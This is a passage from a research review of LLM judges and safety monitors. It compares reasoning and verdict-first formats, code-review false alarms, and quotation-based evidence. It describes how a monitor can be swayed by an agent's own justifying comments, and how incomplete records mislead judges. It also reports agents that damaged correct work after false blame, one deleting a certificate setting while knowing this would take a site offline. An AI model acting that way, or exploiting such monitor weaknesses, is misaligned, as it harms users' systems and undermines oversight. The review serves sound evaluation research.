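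Something about the quick prompt probably hurt the 4B model in particular, and another of the experiments supports this. Laddha and colleagues told five of the judges to play one of six roles, such as a critical reviewer or a supportive teacher. Every role raised Qwen3 4B's quick accuracy across all eight benchmarks, from 87.56% to between 88.35% and 89.74%. With reasoning and no role, it scored 87.81%. If any of six unrelated instructions can raise a judge's accuracy more than thousands of tokens of reasoning, the original quick score is a poor measure of what the judge can do without reasoning.

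Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, did worse on the same benchmark when it reasoned, falling from 91.55% to 75.49%, so reasoning does not always help on general questions.

The strongest judges may have had no room to improve on some benchmarks. On HellaSwag, Phi-4, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% in both formats. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense HellaSwag requires, but the judges also had the correct letter, and it would be odd for different models to fail at matching letters at almost exactly the same rate. A likelier cause is the program that supplied the true labels. It had to extract each student's answer from free text, and if it sometimes picked out the wrong letter, it would have marked correct verdicts as wrong. In that case, the judges could not have scored much above 80% in either format.

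### How reasoning loses a match

The losses in mathematics are small for most of the strong judges and come mainly from GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of the school word problems in GSM8K. With reasoning, Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus, 0.9 on GSM8K, and 0.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The three larger Qwen3 models also lost the most on GSM-Plus.

Qwen2.5 3B lost far more, with its accuracy on GSM-Plus dropping from 96.0% to 85.5%. Laddha and colleagues found that the new errors were concentrated on solutions that were partly correct but ended in a wrong answer. When the judge reasoned, it followed the student's working, found the steps plausible, and approved the result, even though the prompt had told it to ignore the working.

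This failure matters for monitors because the text they inspect often includes a defense of the behavior being checked. A coding agent that has broken a rule may leave a comment explaining why the change was necessary. A monitor that checks only whether the change touches a forbidden file has less chance of being swayed by that comment than one that first works through the agent's explanation.

The study reports accuracy, which cannot show whether reasoning changed the judges' sensitivity or only their criterion. When the top three judges gave quick verdicts, about 60% to 65% of their errors were approvals of wrong answers, which for a monitor are missed problems. The study doesn't report the same figure for their reasoned verdicts.

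### Strict and lenient instructions

The role-playing experiment also shows how reasoning interacts with an instruction to be severe. In the strict role, the judge was to act as a highly critical academic reviewer and lower the score when uncertain. In the lenient role, it was to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. The table shows how each role changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same judge in the same format without a role.

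| Judge | Strict, quick | Strict, reasoned | Lenient, quick | Lenient, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −2.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | −1.4 | −11.9 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.5 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.3 |

The strict role seriously harmed only judges that reasoned. Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points because it raised false alarms after second-guessing correct answers. With ten tokens, it had too little space to reason its way from a correct verdict to a wrong one. The lenient role most harmed Llama 3.1 8B's quick verdicts, because the model began to accept wrong answers that came with a plausible argument. Reasoning reduced this damage.

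Laddha and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives an instruction more chance to influence the judge. With reasoning, the range of accuracy across the six roles widened for three of the five judges but narrowed for the other two. The role hardly affected the two 14-billion-parameter models, with or without reasoning. An operator who tells a small monitor both to reason and to be highly critical should therefore check it for false alarms, but the tone of the instruction may have no effect on a stronger monitor.

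### More effort in models that already reason

Results from small models released in 2024 and 2025 may not apply to current ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no effect of reasoning effort in ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The models were given the answer key and checked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. Each model judged every answer at low and medium effort, with three prompts.

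The judges were correct 96.4% of the time at low effort and 96.5% at medium effort. Changing the effort changed 2.0% of verdicts, and about as many became correct as became incorrect. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed between two identical runs anyway.

There was little room for a difference to appear. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed on 429 of the 600 items. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also used the judges' majority verdict as the true label wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. People labelled the other 47 items by hand. On these harder items, accuracy was 64.5% at low effort and 64.2% at medium, so a little reasoning did as well as a moderate amount when the judges could see the answer key. This is the most informative comparison in the study, but 47 items are few, and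 none of the judges had its reasoning switched off.

The prompt made more difference than the effort. Wrong approvals made up a much smaller share of the errors with a long prompt than with a short instruction. That share can fall because there are fewer wrong approvals or because there are more errors of other kinds, so the drop alone doesn't show that the judge became more vigilant. The counts below are calculated from the reported error totals and shares.

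| Judge and prompt | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models, short instruction | 330 | 76 |
| All ten models, long prompt | 249 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short instruction | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, long prompt | 22 | 54 |

Across 12,000 verdicts with each prompt, the long prompt prevented 81 wrong approvals but caused 150 more wrong rejections. DeepSeek V4 Pro approved slightly more wrong answers with the long prompt. Wrong approvals fell from 82.6% to 28.9% of its errors only because it rejected many more right answers. GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same pattern. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b did catch more wrong answers, with 12 fewer wrong approvals and 16 more wrong rejections.

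None of this can be credited to the reasoning procedure in the long prompt, because the prompt also contained a rubric and 14 worked examples. One of its rules required the judge to check the student's reasoning even when the answer matched the key, and to mark the whole response false for a single critical error. A judge that followed this rule would reject some right answers reached by bad arguments, and the study would count those rejections as errors.

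### Grading without a key

Reasoning might help a judge more when it grades the quality of a text, because it has no answer key to match. An early and influential result in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) gave some support to this idea. ChatGPT rated summaries and chatbot replies, and its ratings agreed better with people's when it also had to explain them than when it gave only a number. Agreement improved whether ChatGPT analysed the text before rating it or explained the rating afterwards, so the order cannot account for the whole improvement.

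Later results are more mixed. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a judge to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts. It scored from 0 to 2 whether each text was fluent, mentioned a given concept, followed an instruction, or was free of toxic content. They began with a prompt from earlier work that asked for an explanation and then a score. When they asked for the score first, the scores agreed better with their own ratings, and the number of tokens per judgment fell from about 150 to 10. Ten tokens are too few for an explanation, so in practice the judge gave only the score.

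Macocco and colleagues do not report how much the agreement improved, and they used only one judge, OLMo 2 32B. But a reader can usually apply their criteria, such as whether a sentence mentions a carrot, at a glance. On toxicity, when the judge scored first, it gave the same rating as a person in 172 of 200 cases.

Researchers can also test a judge without human ratings, by checking whether it contradicts itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair twice, with the order swapped. A consistent judge prefers the same answer both times. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from one model. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave incompatible verdicts on 7% of easy pairs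 and 25% of hard ones.

Feng and colleagues then removed the explanation from the judges' output, which generally made the judges less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, the weaker models became much less consistent, while some of the strongest were as consistent as before or slightly more so. Similarly, in the answer-checking study, the judges that did badly without reasoning gained most from it. The hard-set result also goes against a simple form of the rule, under which reasoning would matter most for the finest distinctions.

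In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent when Feng and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high. Inconsistency also fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. Without a fixed rubric, a judge may reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next, so some of the benefit of reasoning may come from stating a standard and keeping to it.

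A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. Feng and colleagues found that less consistent models also made more errors on questions with known labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But that correlation is across different models, so it does not show that changing the prompt to make one model more consistent also makes it more accurate.

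The result can reverse depending on whose ratings the judge is compared with. Laddha and colleagues had judges score texts from 1 to 5, and compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. On summaries rated by human experts, Phi-4 agreed slightly better with the experts, with a rank correlation of 0.52 against 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning. On 80 conversations rated by two much larger language models, Phi-4-Reasoning agreed far better with those models, at 0.57 against 0.21 for Phi-4. Deeper analysis may help more on the conversations, or a model trained to reason may grade more like other large models without grading more like a person.

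### Recognising harm and working out what happened

Screening for harmful text is mostly a recognition task, and safety classifiers trained to reason have shown little benefit from the reasoning itself. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reported that the largest version of its monitor, also called GuardReasoner, beat Llama Guard 3 by about 20 points of F1. But the two monitors also differed in their training data, and Na's controlled comparison of the same model with and without reasoning showed almost no difference. At a 1% false alarm rate, reasoning usually made safety monitors worse.

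QwQ-32B's reasoning was more useful for detecting hallucinations than for screening harmful text. This may be because checking whether a supplied text supports an answer takes more work, since the judge has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer.

A monitor that watches an AI agent has still more to work out. It may have to infer from a long series of commands whether the agent cheated on a test or acted on a hint it should have ignored. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a weak monitor got better at judging a strong agent as its reasoning effort increased. The improvement was steeper when the monitor could also read the agent's own reasoning. This is the clearest case for giving a monitor more reasoning effort. The contrast with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's null result fits the rule, since their judges had the correct answer in front of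 them.

The rule has exceptions. The smallest judges gained up to 29 points in mathematics although they only had to match an answer to a key, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 points on WinoGrande under the same conditions. In 2023, ChatGPT was better at rating summaries when it explained itself, even on qualities such as fluency that seem easy to recognise. The same question may take one judge several steps while another can answer it by recognition.

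An operator can find out whether a monitor is likely to gain from reasoning by running it without reasoning on a few hundred labeled cases. If it already does well, the results above give little reason to expect a longer answer to improve it. But the losses in mathematics are weaker evidence against reasoning than they seem, because both large answer-checking studies gave their judges an answer key, which a monitor on a forum or in a code review almost never has.

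## What happens when the explanation follows the verdict

When a monitor gives its verdict first, the request for an explanation can influence the verdict, but the explanation itself can't because it hasn't been written yet. This makes verdict-first the output format closest to psychology experiments in which researchers tell people, before they make a judgment, that they will have to justify it afterwards.

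The best evidence comes from code review, where a model reads a requirement and a program and decides whether the program meets the requirement. Researchers can check its verdict by running the program, which they can't do for a verdict on a forum post.

### Three ways to ask for a review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models short Python programs in pairs, one correct and one buggy. They took 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and 40 from QuixBugs, all public collections of programming tasks. The models could not run the code. Each judged every program with three prompts:

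- **Verdict only:** Does the code meet the requirement? Answer yes or no.
- **Explain:** Answer yes or no, then briefly explain why the code does or does not meet the requirement.
- **Explain-and-fix:** Answer yes or no. After a "no", and only then, explain why the code fails and supply a corrected version.

A "no" verdict counts as a flag. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false negative" is a false alarm and their "false positive" is a missed bug. The detection rate is therefore 100% minus their false positive rate.

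On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false alarm rate was 26.2% with the verdict-only prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and fix. But it also caught the four of the 164 bugs that it had missed with the verdict-only prompt. The table shows each model's false alarm rate, averaged over the three benchmarks with equal weights.

| Reviewer | Verdict only | Explain | Explain-and-fix |
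|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |
| Average | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

The average share of missed bugs fell from 11.5% with the verdict-only prompt to 7.9% with the explain-and-fix prompt. The false alarm rate rose in all 15 model-benchmark pairs, by 3.8 to 52 percentage points.

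Asking only for an explanation had no such consistent effect. It raised false alarms in eight pairings, lowered them in six and left one unchanged. GPT-4o and Llama account for all of the average increase, and the other three models raised slightly fewer false alarms on average. Mistral became more lenient on HumanEval, where its false alarm rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1% and the share of bugs it missed rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

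The smaller differences may be noise. Later in the paper, the false alarm rates for the same prompt on HumanEval are 46.0% instead of 36.0% for Claude, and 25.0% instead of 34.1% for Gemini. The increases for GPT-4o are too large to dismiss as noise.

### Faults the reviewers claimed to find

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. In nearly half (48.2%), the models alleged an error in the program's logic, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, they added a requirement that was not in the task. In 13.2%, they alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% they misread the requirement. Few of the reasons concerned style or speed, which should have come up more often if the models had merely become fussier about good practice.

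Explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts they followed. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o as a judge to find these contradictions, without having it assess the code. In 93% of the 61 cases where GPT-4o contradicted itself as a reviewer, it gave a "no" verdict and then an explanation favourable to the program. Gemini usually did the reverse, giving a "yes" verdict and then describing a defect (88% of 147 cases).

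*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same kind of error among models reviewing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Gemma 4 approved a circuit that was supposed to compute the logical function XNOR, then wrote in its explanation that the circuit computed XOR and was therefore buggy. In 15 responses, a model worked out the right answer only after giving the wrong one. When the models had to write their reasons first, they got all 15 right.

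An operator could catch these errors by searching for contradictions, but most false alarms would remain. With the explain-and-fix prompt, GPT-4o flagged about 610 correct programs. Across all of GPT-4o's answers to that prompt, the judge found only 39 explanations that contradicted the verdict or were too unclear to support it, so most of the false alarms came with explanations consistent with the verdict.

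### A replication with newer models

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the original programs and prompts. The six reviewers were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of Qwen 3.8, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 and MiMo V2.6. Farrag also added Java versions of the HumanEval programs and checked all the labels by running the programs on the strongest public tests available, which left 424 programs labelled correct and 612 buggy.

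Farrag calls a false alarm a "false rejection" and a missed bug a "false acceptance". On the audited programs, the false alarm rate was 10.6% with the verdict-only prompt, 14.0% with the explain prompt and 16.0% with explain-and-fix. The missed bug rate hardly changed, at 1.0% for verdict-only and 0.8% for explain-and-fix.

Farrag compared each reviewer's two verdicts on the same program and estimated the increase from verdict only to explain-and-fix at 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 6.7. Before the main run, Farrag had set five points as the smallest increase that would justify changing prompts. The interval includes values below and above five, so the result does not settle whether the effect is large enough to matter. Every reviewer showed an increase, from 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

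Random variation between answers cannot easily explain this, because it would have produced similar numbers of changes in both directions. Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from "yes" to "no" under the longer prompt and only 22 changed from "no" to "yes".

The effect was smaller in two stronger models that Farrag tested separately. False alarms rose by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Haiku, and by 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, compared with 8.3 for Flash.

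### When the "correct" program is wrong

An alarm is false only if the program is correct, and many programs in these benchmarks are not. The MBPP tests in the original study contained assertions, statements that check a program's output, but the code never ran them. Every function that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, every buggy program failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones.

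Those 533 programs included only 91 distinct ones, each counted about six times. A reviewer's correct rejection of one defective program could therefore count as about six false alarms on the benchmark. Stronger tests found eight defective MBPP programs that together appeared 46 times.

One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the "correct" program returns 6. But 7 does not divide 6 factorial (720), so a reviewer that says "no" is right.

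More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, and the prompts told reviewers to ignore indentation. In 28 cases, restoring the indentation produced a program with no known defect. A reviewer that followed the prompt and accepted one of these programs would be scored as missing a bug. Mahmud found a similar fault in chip designs. Six of 120 designs labelled buggy failed their tests only because of simulator quirks, and these six accounted for half of all apparent missed bugs.

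Farrag's audit did not find every faulty label, because tests can miss a defect or contain the same one. Farrag therefore adjudicated disputed programs by checking them against the written requirements. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, 135 of the supposedly correct programs had been rejected by at least one reviewer. Of these, 77 were defective, 29 had ambiguous requirements, and Farrag found no defect in 23. The other six kept their earlier classification. In 29 of the 39 cases this check newly exposed, a reviewer had already named the defect.

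Removing the defective programs lowered the false alarm rates to 3.7% for verdict only and 5.9% for explain-and-fix. The paired increase shrank to 2.2 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 3.2.

| Reviewers and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, explain-and-fix | Missed bugs, verdict only | Missed bugs, explain-and-fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
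| Newer six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Newer six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Newer six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The newer models raised about a third as many false alarms under the same scoring, so faulty labels do not explain the gap between the two studies. In both, explain-and-fix led to about 1.4 times as many false alarms. The bad labels probably inflated the original rates too, and some of the "invented" faults that Jin and Chen catalogued may have been real. Nobody has rescored the original answers against the adjudicated labels.

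The adjudicated rates are probably a little too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Most defects in programs that every reviewer accepted would have been missed, and those programs counted as correctly approved. The rates also depend on how strictly one reads a requirement. Some programs fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a value is too large for a Java integer. If these count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

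### Did the reviewers discriminate better?

These rates determine the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c. A lower c means a stricter reviewer. GPT-4o caught every HumanEval bug with the explain-and-fix prompt, so its rows use the usual correction for rates of 100%.

| Reviewers and labels | Prompt | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, original labels | Verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 2.55 | −0.65 |
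| GPT-4o on HumanEval, original labels | Explain-and-fix | 100% | 73.2% | 2.13 | −1.68 |
| Newer six models, audited labels | Verdict only | 99.0% | 10.6% | 3.57 | −0.54 |
| Newer six models, audited labels | Explain-and-fix | 99.2% | 16.0% | 3.40 | −0.71 |
| Newer six models, adjudicated labels | Verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% | 4.11 | −0.27 |
| Newer six models, adjudicated labels | Explain-and-fix | 99.2% | 5.9% | 3.97 | −0.42 |

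For the audited verdict-only row, z(99.0%) is 2.33 and z(10.6%) is −1.25. d′ is their difference, 3.57 (calculated from unrounded values), and c is the negative of half their sum, −0.54.

GPT-4o clearly became stricter. Its criterion moved by a full unit, and its sensitivity, if anything, fell. In the newer models, the criterion and sensitivity both moved by about 0.15, so the table alone doesn't show that only the criterion changed.

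However, d′ is very unstable when detection is close to 100%. On the audited programs, flagging more readily would by itself have cut missed bugs from 1.0% to 0.5%, but they fell only to 0.8%. The difference is about 11 of roughly 3,670 verdicts, which is within Farrag's margin of error. If the widths of the two bell curves differed as much as in the most extreme pair Cacioli found, flagging more readily would have left 0.7% of bugs missed, a difference of four verdicts from the observed figure.

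The longer prompt therefore most likely mainly changed the reviewers' criterion for calling a program buggy. It almost certainly did not make the newer reviewers much better at telling buggy programs from correct ones, since they already caught 99% of the bugs without it. It is still unclear whether asking for an explanation can improve sensitivity on harder bugs, because these programs left almost no room for improvement.

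### What in the prompt makes reviewers stricter?

People who expect to justify a judgment can also become stricter, but the prompts differ in more than whether they ask for a justification. Two of the three steps in the explain-and-fix prompt describe what to do after a "no", and none describes what to do after a "yes". A model may take this as a hint that the program has a fault.

An explicit accusation can lead a model to spoil good work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents complete a task correctly or take over correct work, then falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The agents could not check the accusation, but the files contained evidence in favour of the existing work. The worst of the 14 models damaged the correct work in 60.06% of its runs. One agent recognised that deleting a certificate setting would take a secure website offline,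 and deleted it anyway. In code review, the model is only asked whether there is a fault, so the effect should be weaker.

Asking for a fix may also cause false alarms. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, an earlier version of the study, Jin and Chen (2025) argued that a model that has to justify its answer and propose a fix starts to assume defects. They wrote two replacement prompts without a fix step. One had the model list the obligations in the requirement and check the code against each. The other had it describe what the code should do and what it actually does, then compare the two. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval was 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt, 28.0% with the list of obligations and 14.6% with the comparison.

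These results don't isolate the effect of asking for a fix, because both replacement prompts also moved the analysis before the verdict. The earlier study also used only correct programs, so a reviewer that had just become more lenient would have scored equally well.

Comparing the explain prompt with the explain-and-fix prompt is a closer test. In Farrag's replication, asking for an explanation raised the false alarm rate by 3.4 points, and asking for a fix as well raised it by another 1.9. In the original study, adding the fix raised Mistral's average rate by 25 points but lowered Llama's by five. However, the two prompts also differ in how they ask for reasons. The explain prompt asks for them whatever the verdict, while the explain-and-fix prompt asks only why the code fails. The extra false alarms could come from this one-sided request rather than from the fix.

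A neutral request for more explanation seems to have little effect. Mahmud tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, none of which used hidden reasoning in the experiment. In the basic format, the model gave its verdict and then a short reason. In a second format, the model had to trace the circuit step by step in its reason, and in two others it gave the reason before the verdict.

| Format | False alarms, GPT-4.1 | False alarms, GPT-4.1 mini | False alarms, Gemma 4 |
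|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% | 53.5% | 38.6% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step reason | 61.4% | 58.8% | 34.2% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% | 23.7% | 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reason, then verdict | 19.3% | 18.4% | 15.8% |

Asking for a step-by-step explanation after the verdict made the answers roughly three times as long, but accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points, and the change was not significant for any of the three models. The same instruction helped when the reasoning came before the verdict, although the two GPT models also missed more bugs in that order. GPT-4.1 mini's missed bugs rose from 2.6% to 14.0%.

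This weakens the idea that a reviewer becomes more careful when it has to write a fuller justification after its verdict. It doesn't rule out an effect of asking for any explanation at all, because even the basic format required a short one. It also suggests that the wording of the request matters more than the amount of explanation.

Giving the verdict first does not always make judges stricter than reasoning first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two fairly small models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met given criteria. The judges marked criteria as met more often when they gave the verdict before the critique, so they caught fewer failures and raised fewer false alarms. In five of eight settings, this order was more accurate than both writing the critique first and giving only a verdict. But the labels used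 as ground truth came from a majority vote of three larger models, which may have shared some of the judges' mistakes.

Hidden reasoning makes the replication harder to interpret. Farrag ran Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort and the other five reviewers at their default reasoning settings, so they could reason before the visible "yes" or "no". A model that has to supply a fix after a "no" can start looking for one in its hidden reasoning. It may therefore draft the explanation before the verdict, even though the verdict comes first in the visible output.

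The effect does not require hidden reasoning, since GPT-4o, which does none, showed the largest average increase. Hidden reasoning could still make the effect larger or smaller in newer models. Running the three prompts on one model with its reasoning on and off would test this.

### What a developer gets for the extra false alarms

The explain-and-fix prompt is a poor choice for a program that acts only on "yes" or "no", because it adds false alarms and catches almost no additional bugs. But a developer who reads the review can use the explanation and the proposed fix. For example, Claude Haiku rejected a function for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that, given 35 and 21, the function would soon keep calling itself with 14 and 21. It then proposed moving the remainder to the other argument, and the repaired function passed its tests.

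Reviews this good were common. Farrag ran the fixes from 3,643 correct rejections of buggy programs, and 93.1% passed the task's tests. The pass rate on the two most demanding sets of tests, 85.1%, is a better guide to how many fixes were right.

Model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. The judges had passed a demanding check by telling genuine explanations from ones that blamed a correct line in the same program, but no person assessed the explanations. Jin and Chen reported much lower figures, between 38% and 75%, because they asked whether the explanation matched the benchmark's category for the bug, such as "value misuse", and a reviewer can point to the faulty line without naming its category.

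The 12 models Mahmud tested correctly detected faulty circuits 1,309 times, and 94% of those detections came with an explanation that named the real defect. Weaker reviewers are less dependable. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuits but correctly explained only 41%. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs, but some of its explanations would send a developer to the wrong line.

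The fixes can also break a working program. Farrag ran 406 fixes for rejected programs that the audit had labelled correct, and 17.5% of the edited programs failed the tests or did not run. Most of these fixes were for programs that later proved defective. Among the 121 fixes for programs that adjudication had not shown to be defective, 28.9% broke the program or could not run.

Farrag projected the adjudicated rates onto 100 programs, 10 of them buggy:

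| Outcome | Verdict only | Explain-and-fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs flagged | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | None requested | 9.2 |

The developer gets about nine usable repairs and two extra false alarms. That is probably worth it if checking a false alarm takes minutes and finding a bug takes an hour, but nobody has timed developers at this work.

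Running the proposed fix can help weed out false alarms. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the same tests, and overrules a "no" verdict if the two behave identically or if only the fix fails. It cut the average false alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3% but let slightly more bugs through. In Farrag's replication, the filter overruled 62 of 195 apparent false alarms on Python programs. It was often right not to overrule the rest, because in 64 cases the fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on an input the requirement allowed, and in 57 of those the requirement supported the fix.

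The filter has to run both the submitted program and the proposed fix. Farrag also tried a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra, that could run programs during its review. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Doing so can show that the fix works, but not that the original was broken. The agent caught every bug but also flagged 18.2% of the correct programs, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six reviewers on the same benchmark.

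A developer might get the explanations and fixes without the extra false alarms by first asking for only a verdict, then requesting the explanation and fix in a second message only if the verdict is "no". At the adjudicated rates, about 13 in every 100 programs would need the second message. Farrag suggests this arrangement but did not test it.

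## What a demand for quotations and observations adds

An evidence-first monitor writes down quotations or observations before its verdict, so they can affect the verdict, as free reasoning can. The advantage of quotations over free reasoning is that a simple program can check whether the quoted words are in the text. This check takes almost no compute, but it catches only one kind of error the monitor can make.

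### A library notice

Suppose a library puts up this notice: "From 3 March the library will close at 5 p.m. on Fridays. Readers can return books through the outside slot at any time. The change does not apply in school holidays."

A model summarises it for a newsletter: "From March, the library closes at 6 p.m. on Fridays. Readers can return books at any hour." The closing time is wrong, and the exception for school holidays is missing.

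A monitor comparing the two texts works in four steps. It selects passages, here "closes at 6 p.m." from the summary and "will close at 5 p.m." from the notice. It states what they show, which is that the times conflict. It weighs the conflict, which matters because some readers will arrive to find the doors locked. Then it flags the summary. Every step can fail:

| Failure | What the monitor does | Does a text match catch it? |
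|---|---|---|
| Missed passage | Quotes only the sentences about returning books, and passes the summary | No |
| Invented quotation | Attributes to the notice the words "will not open on Fridays" | Yes |
| Padding | Quotes "at any hour" and objects that the library is not open all night | No |
| Omission | Checks each sentence of the summary and never mentions school holidays | No |
| Misreading | Quotes both closing times and calls them consistent | No |
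| Ignored evidence | Notes that the times conflict, then passes the summary | No |

A monitor is likely to pad its list when the prompt demands a minimum number of problems. The summary contains one false statement, so a monitor that must quote three suspicious passages has to pick two harmless ones and argue that they are suspicious. CARO's moderation prompt creates the same pressure with a minimum of one, because it tells a model to extract harmful content even from harmless sentences.

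Omissions are hard to support with quotations because the summary has no words to quote. The monitor can quote the notice's sentence about school holidays, and a program can confirm that the sentence is there, but not that the summary fails to convey it, since the summary might have said "in term time" instead. A prompt that asks only for suspicious passages from the summary will tend to miss omissions. It would be better to have the monitor go through the notice and check whether each important point appears in the summary.

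A check that quotations match their source needs some tolerance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accepted a quotation if it matched the source exactly, if it differed only in things like capitals and symbols, or if an ellipsis replaced words in the middle. Allowing ellipses is risky because a check that compared only the words on either side of the gap would pass "The change does … apply in school holidays" even if the omitted word was "not".

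### Accurate quotations that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and support every claim with a verbatim quotation. A program checked the wording, and a model judge decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. The models were not acting as monitors, but the results show that quotations can be accurate and still fall far short of adequate evidence.

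Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. Nearly all the other claims had partial support. If a claim states a drug's dose and the patient's age, for instance, a quotation that gives only the dose partly supports it. The missing support was usually in sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%.

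Some smaller models failed at the earlier stage, the text match, which only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed. Altered or invented quotations were therefore mainly a problem with small models in this test. Several of the largest models quoted accurately but too little, so a moderator would still have to open the source.

A monitor can also quote a source accurately and still be wrong if the source is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four judges check whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an old document and a newer one, but no statement that one replaced the other. In some runs they also saw a line from an amendment record. For 24 outdated documents, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line showed the old document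 as in force.

Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge's reason was that a newer document had replaced the one cited. Otherwise, a judge that objected to something else in the answer would have received credit for a fault it had not found. Given only the two documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 faults. When it was also given the incomplete record, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

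Catches also fell when the line in the record said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, so the drop did not depend on a false statement. The judges treated the gap in the record as evidence that nothing was wrong. A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms on documents that a newer one had updated without replacing. An operator who requires a monitor to cite a policy list or a log should probably include such a warning and expect more false alarms as a result.

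### Longer lists contain more real and more invented problems

OpenAI researchers ran into the padding problem when they trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT quoted sections of a program and commented on each. To test it, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT and human reviewers also critiqued these programs, and contractors rated all the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

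CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or a bug that did not exist. Human critiques contained far fewer of these spurious problems.

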